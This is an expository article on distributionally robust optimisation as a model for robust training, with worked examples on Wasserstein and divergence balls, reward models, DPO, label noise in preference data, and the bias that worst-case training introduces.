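# Distributionally robust estimation as a model for robust training: guarantees, bias and the limits of bias correction

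## What is distribution shift, and why train against its worst case?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) fits a statistical model to perform tolerably across a set of possible data sources, including some that differ from the source of the training data. It addresses distribution shift, a difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one the system meets in use. (A distribution assigns a probability to every possible data point.) A spam filter faces a shift when spammers change their wording. A language model that learned from American annotators faces one when people in Delhi start using it. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the method to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Researchers have since applied it to machine learning and, more recently,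 to training language models on human preferences. Protecting against shift biases the estimate away from the one the data alone suggest. Statisticians have proposed a correction that removes this bias, but it may not preserve the protection.

### Fitting a model to a sample

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of users prefer a short answer to a long one. The developer asks ten people, and seven choose the short answer. Write each reply as ξ, with ξ = 1 for short and ξ = 0 for long. The number the developer has to set is the parameter, θ, which serves here as a forecast of the next reply. A loss ℓ(θ, ξ) measures how badly a value of θ fits a reply, and a common choice is the squared error, (θ − ξ)². Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training, picks the θ with the smallest average loss on the sample:

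min over θ of (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ, ξᵢ)

With seven ones and three zeros, the average is 0.7(1 − θ)² + 0.3θ². It is smallest at θ = 0.7, the share of ones in the sample.

An estimator is the rule that turns a sample into an estimate of θ. A different sample of ten people would probably give a different estimate, so we judge the rule by how it behaves over many samples. Its bias is the gap between its average estimate and the truth. If the true share is 0.6, the sample share averages 0.6, so its bias is zero. Its variance, the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, is 0.6 × 0.4 / 10 = 0.024, so a typical estimate is off by about 0.15.

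Another rule goes halfway from the sample share to one half, so that 0.7 becomes 0.6. Its average is 0.55, a bias of −0.05, but its variance drops to 0.006. Expected squared error equals squared bias plus variance, which comes to 0.024 for ERM and 0.0085 for the biased rule. Bias reduces the error here, but with a true share of 0.9 the same rule's expected squared error is several times that of ERM.

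### Learning from comparisons

Language models learn from human judgement in much the same way, with a more complicated loss. Developers show people two responses to a prompt and ask which is better. Data workers were still making these comparisons for Anthropic's Claude 4, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI developers collect this data.

The usual statistical account of these choices is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and lets the chance of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

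P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50 per cent chance, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent.

A reward model is a neural network r_θ that learns to produce these scores. In each comparison, the annotator chose response y_w and rejected response y_l, and the loss is −log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l)). If the chosen response scores 1 higher, the loss is 0.31; if the rejected response scores 1 higher, it is 1.31. Minimising the average loss over a data set is again ERM.

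In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then guides the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy, π. Developers adjust π to maximise

E[r_θ(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the language model before this step. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the response probabilities have moved from π_ref, and the temperature β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give one reason for the penalty that already has to do with shift: it keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate.

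Their own contribution, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does away with the separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution,

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). Computing Z(x) would take a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. That leaves a loss in terms of the policy:

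ℓ_DPO = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Before training, both ratios equal one and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, with β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626. DPO is also ERM, with each comparison as one data point, so theorems about ERM and its robust alternatives may apply to preference training.

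### Three mismatches

A fitted model can perform poorly for reasons that call for different remedies. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three: the sample is too small to represent its source, the distribution shifts after training, or the data are contaminated before training. Here P* denotes the distribution that generated the training data, P_n the sample of n points, and Q the distribution in use.

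When the sample is too small, P_n is a poor estimate of P*, even though Q equals P*. The ten replies above, for example, gave 0.7 when the true value was 0.6. Preference data can have this problem on a much larger scale, because a data set may contain many comparisons from few people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) counts 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators in the HH data, a widely used set that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), who built the set, report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80 per cent of their data. If the question is what people in general want, the number of people is surely a better guide to n than the number of comparisons.

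Bai and colleagues also tested for overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the sample. They split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one model and compared its scores from both. The scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the policy scored higher on the model it was optimised against than on the other. Since both halves came from the same source, the policy was exploiting peculiarities of one half.

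If the distribution shifts after training, Q differs from P*, and no amount of extra data from P* will close the gap. The HH annotators recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk were based in the United States, and all the comparisons are in English. An assistant's users may well be elsewhere. India has 100 million weekly ChatGPT users, second only to the United States, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market*. People aged 18 to 24 also send a larger share of the messages there, just under half compared with about a third worldwide, according to OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026).

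Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured how much accuracy reward models lose under distribution shift. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons, picked the preferred response 79 per cent of the time on HelpSteer3's own test set and 61 per cent of the time on the helpfulness part of HH. The same network trained on HH reached 73 per cent there, so the shift accounts for about 12 points of the 18-point drop. Across all their pairs of data sets, the average loss from shift was about 5 points. The data sets differ in prompts, response length and labelling rules, so we can't tell from these numbers which difference causes the loss.

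Differences between countries look smaller by this measure. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, compared a general reward model with the choices of raters in seven countries and found 58.6 per cent agreement on average, which rose to 62.1 per cent after training on each country's own data. In South Africa, however, local training lowered agreement from 64.1 to 61.8 per cent, and the researchers had to exclude several other countries for lack of participants. Collecting local data is the obvious way to address a shift, but it can bring back the small-sample problem. Nationality is also a crude label. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide variation in preferences within each country.

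Preference training can also move a model away from some of its users. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared several seven-billion-parameter models before and after preference tuning. Agreement with survey answers from the United States rose relative to agreement with answers from Jordan, China and Nigeria, but not relative to Brazil, Germany or Australia. Some shift comes from the training procedure even when the users stay the same. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the case in which reinforcement learning leads a policy to produce responses unlike any that the reward model was trained on.

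Contamination changes the training data before the estimator is fitted. Here Q equals P*, but the sample no longer reflects either. Swapped labels are the standard example in preference data. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) estimates that about 25 per cent of labels in the HH data are wrong, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39 per cent. The gap between these estimates suggests how hard the error rate is to measure, since nobody has the true labels to check against.

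Randomly swapping preference labels shrinks the reward gaps that a Bradley-Terry model fits. If people prefer one response 90 per cent of the time and a quarter of the labels are flipped, that response is preferred in only 70 per cent of the data, and its fitted lead in reward falls from 2.2 to 0.85. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found the same effect in experiments. Swapping about 16 per cent of the HH labels at random was enough to halve the average reward gap in a small reward model, while a model with two billion parameters required about 33 per cent.

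It isn't always clear which disagreements are errors. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63 per cent of comparisons, where chance would give 50. Some of the disagreement was error, since the crowdworkers often preferred responses with dead links despite instructions to reward honesty. But if one person likes detail, another finds it tiresome, and both are future users, then neither label is wrong. Whether a dissenting label counts as contamination therefore depends on whom the developer means to serve.

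Blanchet and colleagues choose the remedy according to when the problem occurs. A small sample and a later shift both do their harm after the developer has fixed θ, so the developer has to prepare for possible harm in advance, using DRO. Contamination occurs before θ is fixed, so the developer can try to undo it, which calls for estimators that behave in nearly the opposite way.

### The worst-case objective

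DRO replaces the average loss on the sample with the largest expected loss over a set of distributions:

min over θ of max over Q in B(P_n) of E_Q[ℓ(θ, ξ)]

B(P_n) is the ambiguity set, the collection of distributions against which the developer wants protection. One can read the formula as a game in which the developer picks θ, knowing that an opponent will then pick the Q in the set that makes that θ perform worst. Most current work takes B(P_n) to be a ball of radius ρ around P_n. In a Wasserstein ball, ρ limits how much probability mass can move, weighted by distance, to get from P_n to Q. At ρ = 0 the ball contains only P_n, and DRO reduces to ERM. The formula works with any loss; *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) uses the DPO loss.

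In the example of the ten replies, suppose the opponent can set the share q of users who prefer short answers anywhere within 0.3 of the sample's 0.7, so between 0.4 and 1. The expected loss of a forecast θ is then (θ − q)² + q(1 − q). The opponent maximizes this loss by choosing q = 0.4 if θ is above one half and q = 1 if θ is below it. The robust forecast is therefore exactly 0.5, where the loss is the same for every q.

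| Share preferring short answers in use | Loss of ERM (θ = 0.7) | Loss of the robust forecast (θ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 (no shift) | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The robust forecast reduces the worst-case loss from 0.33 to 0.25, but it increases the loss by 0.04 if there is no shift and by 0.16 if users move the other way. It also no longer carries any information about what users like, which tends to happen when the radius is large. With ρ = 0.1, the robust forecast is 0.6, and both the reduction in worst-case loss and the increase in loss without a shift shrink to 0.01.

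The usual alternative to training against the worst case is to minimise expected loss, but that requires a distribution for the future, which the developer lacks. Kuhn and colleagues point out that decisions tuned to one assumed distribution can be sensitive to errors in it. Min-max training instead guarantees that the expected loss is no higher than the min-max value under any Q in the set, and no other θ has a lower worst-case expected loss. Kuhn and colleagues also connect DRO with ambiguity aversion, the tendency of people to prefer known odds to unknown ones. This explains why the criterion appeals to people, but it is a weak reason to train a model this way.

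However, the ceiling may guard against an improbable shift. Kuhn and colleagues describe the older method of robust optimisation, which prepares for the worst single outcome, as potentially too conservative. DRO is less conservative because it works with distributions, but it still doesn't account for how likely each one is. In the example, suppose the share either stays at 0.7 or drops to 0.4. The robust forecast then has the lower average loss only if the probability of the drop is above one in three. A developer with good reason to think the drop is less likely than that should prefer ERM. If an adversary chooses the shift, past frequencies are a poor guide to that probability, and the argument for the worst-case criterion is much stronger.

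## How does a Wasserstein robust estimator work?

A Wasserstein robust estimator minimises the worst-case loss over every distribution that an adversary could produce by moving the training points a limited distance. There are infinitely many such distributions, but for common losses the worst case reduces to the training error plus a penalty on large coefficients. Statisticians call such penalties regularisation and used them long before anyone connected them with distribution shift.

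### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

Kuhn and colleagues picture two distributions as two piles of sand. A transport plan states how much sand goes from each place in one pile to each place in the other, and the transport cost c(ξ, ξ′) is the price of moving one unit of mass from ξ to ξ′. If the price is a distance d raised to a power p, the cheapest plan defines the p-Wasserstein distance:

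W_p(P, Q) = ( min over π of E_π[d(ξ, ξ′)^p] )^(1/p)

Here π is a transport plan, written as a joint distribution in which ξ follows P and ξ′ follows Q.

Suppose the sample has two points, at 0 and 4, each with probability one half, and Q has its two points at 0 and 6. The optimal plan leaves the mass at 0 in place and moves the mass at 4 to 6. Half the mass travels a distance of 2, so W₁ = 1 and W₂ = √(½ × 2²) ≈ 1.41. Sending 0 to 6 and 4 to 0 would also produce Q, but the average distance would be 5. If Q instead has its points at 1 and 5, all the mass travels a distance of 1, and W₁ and W₂ both equal 1. With p = 1, moving half the mass a distance of 2 therefore counts the same as moving all of it a distance of 1, while a higher p gives long moves more weight.

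The Wasserstein ball of radius ρ contains every distribution Q with W_p(P_n, Q) ≤ ρ. The example of the ten replies used an order-1 ball of radius 0.3, because it let the share who prefer short answers vary by up to 0.3, and changing a reply from 1 to 0 moves it a distance of 1.

Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, note that the worst-case loss is infinite in general when the loss grows faster than the p-th power of distance. Squared error therefore needs an order p of at least 2. In an order-1 ball of radius ρ, the adversary can move a small fraction ε of the mass a distance of ρ/ε, because the fraction times the distance is ρ. Squared error at that distance is of the order of (ρ/ε)², so it adds about ρ²/ε to the average, which grows without limit as ε shrinks.

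### Fixing the labels

In supervised learning, a data point is a pair of an input x and a label y, and the modeller has to decide what it costs to change each. A common choice is

c((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ‖x − x′‖² if y = y′, and ∞ otherwise.

Changing a label has infinite transport cost, which exceeds any finite budget, so the adversary can move only the inputs. The overall distribution of labels therefore stays the same as in the sample. Moving an input while its label stays fixed can still change the relation between inputs and labels.

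Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016) adopted this cost in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* because it makes the robust estimator exactly match regularised estimators already in use. Gao and colleagues consider it reasonable for tasks such as image recognition, where the labels are correct. It is harder to defend when a quarter or more of the labels may be wrong, as some estimates suggest for preference data.

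### From a search over distributions to a search around each point

For a fixed θ, the adversary chooses the transport plan that maximises the expected loss. The plan may split each data point's mass among any number of destinations, so a direct search is impractical. Duality, a standard optimisation technique, breaks the problem into one small search per data point.

The data points depend on one another only through the shared budget: the average of d(ξᵢ, z)^p over all the mass may not exceed ρ^p. Replace this budget with a price, so that the adversary may move mass any distance but pays λ per unit of transport cost. The adversary can now deal with each point separately. It sends ξᵢ to the destination z where the loss, less the charge for getting there, is highest:

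φ_λ(ξᵢ) = max over z of [ℓ(θ, z) − λ d(ξᵢ, z)^p]

The expected loss under any Q in the ball equals the loss net of charges plus the charges themselves. The net loss can't exceed the average of φ_λ(ξᵢ), and the charges can't exceed λρ^p. Every price λ ≥ 0 therefore gives a ceiling on the worst-case loss. Strong duality is the theorem that the lowest of these ceilings is exact:

max over Q of E_Q[ℓ(θ, ξ)] = min over λ ≥ 0 of [λρ^p + (1/n) Σ φ_λ(ξᵢ)]

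The right-hand side has a single unknown, λ, in place of a whole distribution. *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen, 2021) checks the theorem for finitely many possible data points. In that case, the adversary's problem is a linear programme and the right-hand side is its standard dual. The general version requires little more of the loss than a weak form of continuity in the data.

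In the ten-reply example, the loss at θ = 0.7 is 0.09 on a reply of 1 and 0.49 on a reply of 0, so turning a 1 into a 0 raises the loss by 0.40. The adversary makes this change if λ is below 0.4 but not if it is above. The upper bound on the worst-case loss is lowest at λ = 0.4, where it equals 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.33. This matches the worst-case loss found earlier by trying every share. The minimizing λ is also the rate at which the worst-case loss grows with the radius, so increasing the radius by 0.01 adds 0.004 to the loss.

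### The closed form for squared loss

Linear regression with one feature predicts y by θx and has loss (y − θx)². Write rᵢ = yᵢ − θxᵢ for the residual, the error on point i. If the labels are fixed and the adversary moves xᵢ by Δ, the residual becomes rᵢ − θΔ. With p = 2, the search around each point is

max over Δ of [(rᵢ − θΔ)² − λΔ²]

If λ is below θ², the loss grows faster than the charge and the maximum is infinite. If λ is above θ², the maximum is rᵢ² λ/(λ − θ²). Averaging over the data replaces rᵢ² with the mean squared error, MSE(θ), and duality gives

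worst-case loss = min over λ > θ² of [λρ² + MSE(θ) λ/(λ − θ²)]

Setting the derivative to zero yields λ = θ² + |θ|√MSE(θ)/ρ. Substituting this back gives MSE(θ) + 2ρ|θ|√MSE(θ) + ρ²θ², which is a perfect square:

worst-case loss = (√MSE(θ) + ρ|θ|)²

The square root of the worst-case loss is the root mean squared error plus ρ times the size of the coefficient θ. This penalty makes sense because a large θ turns a small change in x into a large change in the prediction.

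With several features, a norm of θ replaces |θ|, and the modeller's choice of distance between inputs determines which norm. Euclidean distance gives the Euclidean norm. If distance means the largest change in any single feature, the penalty is the sum of the absolute coefficients, ‖θ‖₁. Minimising √MSE(θ) + ρ‖θ‖₁ is the square-root lasso, which Belloni, Chernozhukov and Wang introduced in 2011. This penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, which statisticians value when only a few of many features matter.

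The equivalence means that fitting a square-root lasso also trains against the worst case in a Wasserstein ball, and that the penalty weight is the distance inputs may move. But the equivalence depends on the transport cost. If the cost of moving labels is the same as that of moving inputs, Blanchet, Kang and Murthy show that the Euclidean penalty becomes ρ√(1 + ‖θ‖²), which never falls below ρ however small the coefficients are.

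A similar result holds for logistic regression with p = 1. The logistic loss never rises faster than its argument, so moving an input a given distance can raise the loss by at most that distance times the norm of θ. If the labels are fixed, the worst-case loss is exactly the average logistic loss plus ρ‖θ‖, where the norm again matches the distance. The Bradley-Terry loss has this form if the reward is linear in known features, but a neural network's reward is not linear in this way.

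### A running example

Suppose a feature x has mean 0 and variance 1, and the label is y = x + e, where e is independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true coefficient is 1. Also suppose the sample is so large that P_n is practically the same as P*, which makes sampling error negligible. Then MSE(θ) = 1 + (1 − θ)². ERM returns θ = 1, and its loss without a shift is 1, all of it due to noise.

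With fixed labels and p = 2, the robust estimate minimises √(1 + (1 − θ)²) + ρ|θ|. The solution is θ = 1 − ρ/√(1 − ρ²) for ρ below 0.71 and zero above that. At ρ = 0.5, the adversary may move inputs by a root-mean-square distance of half a standard deviation, and the robust estimate is about 0.42. The worst-case loss is then 2.25 for ERM and 1.87 for the robust estimate.

| Radius ρ | Robust coefficient | Robust loss, no shift | Robust loss, worst case | ERM loss, worst case |
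|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.57 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 1.33 | 1.87 | 2.25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

At ρ = 0.5, robust training lowers the worst-case loss by 0.38 but raises the loss without a shift by 0.33. At ρ = 1, the model ignores the feature, so moving the feature can't raise its loss. Kuhn and colleagues report that Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal found the same tendency in investment, where the robust portfolio approaches an equal split across all assets as the radius grows without limit. A developer therefore needs a principled way to choose ρ.

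The estimate of 0.42 is also far from the true coefficient. Because the sample is practically unlimited, this gap is bias, and more data won't close it while ρ stays fixed. In small samples the same shrinkage can be useful. Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen simulated 1,000 data sets of 100 points each, with two features whose correlation was −0.95, 0 or 0.95. When the features were strongly correlated, the data barely distinguished the two coefficients, so the ERM estimates varied widely between data sets. The robust estimates varied much less but were pulled towards zero.

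The estimate depends considerably on whether the adversary can change labels. If it can move them at the same transport cost as inputs, the robust coefficient at ρ = 0.5 is 0.70 and its worst-case loss is 2.74, compared with 2.91 for ERM. The estimate moves less than it does with fixed labels, even though the adversary is stronger, because shrinking θ gives no protection against a change in y. Enlarging the ball to allow more kinds of change therefore doesn't necessarily make the estimate more cautious.

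### What the worst case looks like

The derivation for squared loss also yields the distribution that attains the worst case. The best move for point i is

Δᵢ = −ρ sign(θ) rᵢ / √MSE(θ)

The adversary moves each input in the direction that increases its error, and moves inputs with larger errors further. Every residual grows by the same factor, 1 + ρ|θ|/√MSE(θ), and the root mean square of the moves is exactly ρ.

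In the running example, the adversary responds to ERM by shifting each x by −0.5e. This changes each residual from e to 1.5e, which gives the loss of 2.25. In the shifted data, the feature has variance 1.25 and the best coefficient is only 0.4. To the modeller, the feature has become a less reliable predictor of the label.

The adversary's best response to the robust coefficient is to replace x with 0.75x − 0.43e. The best coefficient for the resulting distribution is 0.42, which is the robust estimate. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair is an equilibrium of the game. Blanchet, Murthy and Si (2019), in *Confidence Regions in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation*, prove under fairly general conditions that the value of the game is the same whichever player moves first. A robust estimate can then be read as the result of ordinary training on data from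 an unfavourable future. One of their conditions is that the loss is convex in θ, meaning that it never curves downwards. Neural networks don't generally satisfy this condition.

To carry out this attack, the adversary has to know the noise in each label and move the input accordingly. An accidental shift is unlikely to follow the label noise in this way. Suppose instead that, in use, the inputs pick up independent measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.5. This distribution also lies in the ball, but the loss of ERM is only 1.25, lower than the robust estimate's 1.38. Both losses are unchanged if every input instead moves by 0.5 in the same direction. The case for the robust estimate is strongest when the shift is correlated with the model's errors, as it would be under a deliberate adversary.

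Raising p limits how unevenly the adversary can spread its moves. When p is infinite, no point may move further than ρ, and the problem becomes adversarial training, in which developers train a network on inputs altered slightly to mislead it. If the noise in the running example is normally distributed, the worst-case loss of ERM at ρ = 0.5 falls from 2.25 to 2.05, because the adversary can no longer move the points with the largest errors further than ρ by moving other points less.

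Lowering p does the reverse. For logistic regression with p = 1, there may be no worst distribution, only a sequence of distributions whose losses approach the worst case. Gao and colleagues' proof relies on moving inputs towards infinity, where the logistic loss approaches its maximum slope. The adversary gets closer to the bound by moving a smaller and smaller fraction of the data further and further away. The resulting penalty is sensible, but making one user in a million astronomically extreme is probably not the kind of shift a developer has in mind.

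### The gradient penalty

Most losses have no closed form like the one for squared error. For a smooth loss and a small radius, a good approximation is still available. A small move Δ changes the loss by about ∇ℓ · Δ, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the data. (Training algorithms use the gradient with respect to θ.) With p = 2 and Euclidean distance, the adversary does best to move each point along its gradient, by an amount proportional to the gradient's length. This gives

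worst-case loss ≈ E_{P_n}[ℓ(θ, ξ)] + ρ √( E_{P_n}‖∇ℓ(θ, ξ)‖² )

*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) calls the exact difference between the worst-case loss and the average loss the Wasserstein regulariser.

*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* links that regulariser to a penalty on the loss's gradient when p = 2 and on the loss's steepest slope when p = 1.

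Gao and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on the error of the approximation. If the change in the loss's gradient between two points is at most proportional to the distance between them, the error is of order ρ², so halving the radius ρ cuts the error to about a quarter. The error is larger for less smooth losses.

For squared loss with fixed labels, the gradient with respect to x is −2θr, and the approximation is MSE(θ) + 2ρ|θ|√MSE(θ). It omits the exact formula's ρ²θ² term. At θ = 1, it gives 2.00 instead of 2.25 when ρ = 0.5, and 1.20 instead of 1.21 when ρ = 0.1. Minimising the approximation at ρ = 0.5 yields a coefficient of 0.57 instead of 0.42, but the true worst-case loss of that coefficient is 1.89, barely above the optimum of 1.87. The approximation is therefore decent for training a model but poor for certifying one, since here it understates the loss the model could suffer.

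The dropped term also explains why an undirected shift does little harm. When every input moves by 0.5 in the same direction, the first-order changes in ERM's loss cancel out, and only ρ²θ² = 0.25 remains. Independent measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.5 adds the same 0.25, although it is a much smaller shift in Wasserstein distance. If the data are normal, the optimal transport plan for it covers a distance of only about 0.16, while the uniform move covers 0.5 and reaches the edge of the ball.

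### Reweighting the sample instead of moving it

A divergence ball limits how much Q may change the probabilities of the observed points. Let the weight wᵢ be the probability of point i under Q divided by its probability in the sample, 1/n. A weight of 2 means points like i are twice as common in use as in training.

| Ball | Quantity that may not exceed ρ | How the adversary sets the weights |
|---|---|---|
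| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | Average of wᵢ log wᵢ | They rise exponentially with the loss |
| Chi-squared | Average of (wᵢ − 1)² | They rise in a straight line with the loss, until some reach zero |
| Total variation | Half the average size of wᵢ − 1 | Weight goes from the lowest losses to the highest |

The KL and chi-squared divergences are infinite if Q gives any probability to a point outside the sample, so a ball defined by either contains only reweighted versions of the data. Total variation allows new points, and its value does not depend on how far they are from the sample, but Kuhn and colleagues note that most research excludes such points. The KL penalty in RLHF uses the same divergence to compare the response probabilities of two language models, not two data distributions.

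The same radius allows a different amount of change in each ball. To lower the share preferring short answers from 0.7 to 0.4, the adversary needs a radius of 0.3 in total variation, 0.43 in chi-squared and 0.19 in KL.

Reweighting also leads to a different penalty. If no weight reaches zero, the worst-case loss in a chi-squared ball is the average loss plus √(ρ Var(ℓ)), where Var(ℓ) is the variance of the loss across the sample. The 2024 review by Blanchet and colleagues gives the corresponding approximation for other smooth divergences at small radii. A divergence ball therefore penalises a model for doing much worse on some points than on others, while a Wasserstein ball penalises it for being sensitive to changes in its inputs.

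The two penalties can give very different estimates. Suppose the feature and the noise in the running example are both normally distributed. For every θ, the squared residual is then MSE(θ) times the square of a standard normal variable. The worst-case reweighting multiplies the expected loss by a factor that depends only on the radius, so the worst-case loss is lowest where MSE(θ) is lowest, at the true coefficient θ = 1. A KL or chi-squared ball of any size therefore leaves the estimate at 1, while a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.5 lowers it to 0.42.

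The appropriate ball depends on the shift the developer wants to guard against. If the same kinds of users will appear in different proportions, reweighting describes the change directly. Duchi and Namkoong, whose work Blanchet and colleagues review, argue that divergence balls can protect minority groups, because the adversary puts more weight on any group the model serves badly. But reweighting can only protect groups that are in the sample. For example, it can't add Hindi prompts to the English-only HH data. A Wasserstein ball can include such prompts if the developer has a sensible measure of the distance between English and Hindi prompts and sets a radius large enough to cover it.

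A developer who expects both kinds of change can model them together. Blanchet and colleagues describe a ball in which each data point starts with a weight of 1, and the adversary has a single budget for moving points and changing their weights. In the worst case, the adversary moves inputs along the gradient of the loss and gives more weight to the points where the loss is high.

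## What do the guarantees promise about new data?

Theorems about robust estimators give three kinds of guarantee about new data. A source guarantee limits the loss on P*, the distribution that generated the training sample. A worst-case guarantee limits the highest loss over a ball of distributions. A target guarantee limits the loss on Q, the particular distribution on which the model is used. In the running example with ρ = 0.5, the robust estimate had a lower worst-case loss than ERM but a higher loss on P* and under measurement error. A developer who expects a shift probably wants a target guarantee most, but researchers have concentrated on the other two. Kuhn and colleagues leave target guarantees out of their survey and describe the statistical properties of DRO in general as underexplored.

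Kuhn and colleagues also separate two ways of stating a source guarantee. One limits the excess risk, which is the gap between the estimate's loss and the lowest loss any θ could achieve. The other limits what they call out-of-sample disappointment, by giving a ceiling on the estimate's loss that the developer can compute from the sample. The ceiling can hold even when the estimate is poor. At ρ = 1 in the running example, the robust coefficient is zero and its loss equals the ceiling of 2.00, but ERM has half that loss.

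### A radius for sampling error

The simplest way to get such a ceiling is to make the ball large enough to contain P*. The true loss of any θ then can't exceed its worst-case loss over the ball, so the min-max value is an out-of-sample guarantee. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2018) used this approach. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives the required radius as order n^(−1/d) for data in d dimensions, or n^(−1/2) if d is 2 or less.

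The exponent reflects how sparsely a sample covers high-dimensional space. Suppose P* spreads its mass evenly over a unit cube in ten dimensions, and the sample has 10,000 points. Wherever the points fall, more than half of the cube is over a third of a side length from the nearest one, so transport has to move mass at least that far to turn P_n into P*. Halving the distance takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much data. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. Neural networks often represent a piece of text by thousands of numbers. Even with d = 1,000, n^(−1/d) is 0.99 for the 169,352 comparisons in the HH data, so that much data barely reduces the radius.

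A radius of this size can introduce a large bias. With ten dimensions and 10,000 points, n^(−1/d) is 0.40. Ignoring constants, a radius of 0.40 would shrink a true coefficient of 1 to 0.56 in the running example, purely to protect against sampling error that hardly affects ERM.

Requiring the ball to contain P* is stricter than necessary. The order-1 Wasserstein distance between P_n and P* is the largest difference between their averages of any function whose slope is at most 1. These functions include very irregular ones that no sensible model would produce as a loss. The sample averages only need to be accurate for losses that the model can produce, and averages of a few well-behaved functions have errors of order n^(−1/2) in any dimension.

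Blanchet, Kang and Murthy required only that the ball contain some distribution with the same optimal parameter as P*. Suppose each data point consists of ten measurements, each with variance 1, and the parameter is the vector of their means. Shifting every point by the same amount until the sample average equals the true mean gives such a distribution. With 10,000 points, the shift is typically about √(10/10,000), or 0.03, compared with the 0.40 above. This gives a confidence region, a set that contains the true parameter with a chosen probability in large samples, but it doesn't by itself give an upper bound on the loss.

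Gao's *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives bounds on the loss that avoid the curse of dimensionality. The gradient penalty helps explain why. For a fixed θ, the average loss on the sample differs from the true average by about √(Var(ℓ)/n), and the penalty is about ρ times the root-mean-square gradient of the loss. If the data are standard normal, the variance of any smooth function is at most its mean squared gradient, whatever the dimension. A radius of ρ = 1.64/√n therefore makes the penalty large enough to cover the sampling error about 95 per cent of the time.

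This calculation applies to a θ fixed in advance. If a developer picks θ after seeing the data, the penalty must cover the error for every θ at once, which requires a larger constant for a more flexible model. Gao accounts for this with a version of Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a model's losses can track random noise. The ceiling holds for the robust estimate itself, and correcting that estimate for bias weakens the ceiling.

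### A radius for a lasting shift

All of these radii shrink to zero as the sample grows, which is appropriate for controlling overfitting because the sampling error shrinks too. But the distance between the distributions for American annotators and users in Delhi stays the same however many comparisons a developer collects in the United States.

Suppose a developer in the running example has 10,000 data points and sets ρ = 1/√n. The radius is then 0.01 and the robust coefficient is 0.99. Under an adversarial shift of size 0.5, the loss can reach 2.24, compared with 2.25 for ERM and 1.87 for an estimate with a radius of 0.5. Li and colleagues conclude that a vanishing radius effectively makes DRO a tool against overfitting. A developer worried about a shift has to keep ρ at least as large as the expected shift and accept the resulting bias.

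One could cover a lasting shift by using a larger ball around P_n. If Q is within D of P*, the ball contains Q when its radius is D plus the distance from P_n to P*. This brings back the curse of dimensionality, since the distance from P_n to P* is of order n^(−1/d).

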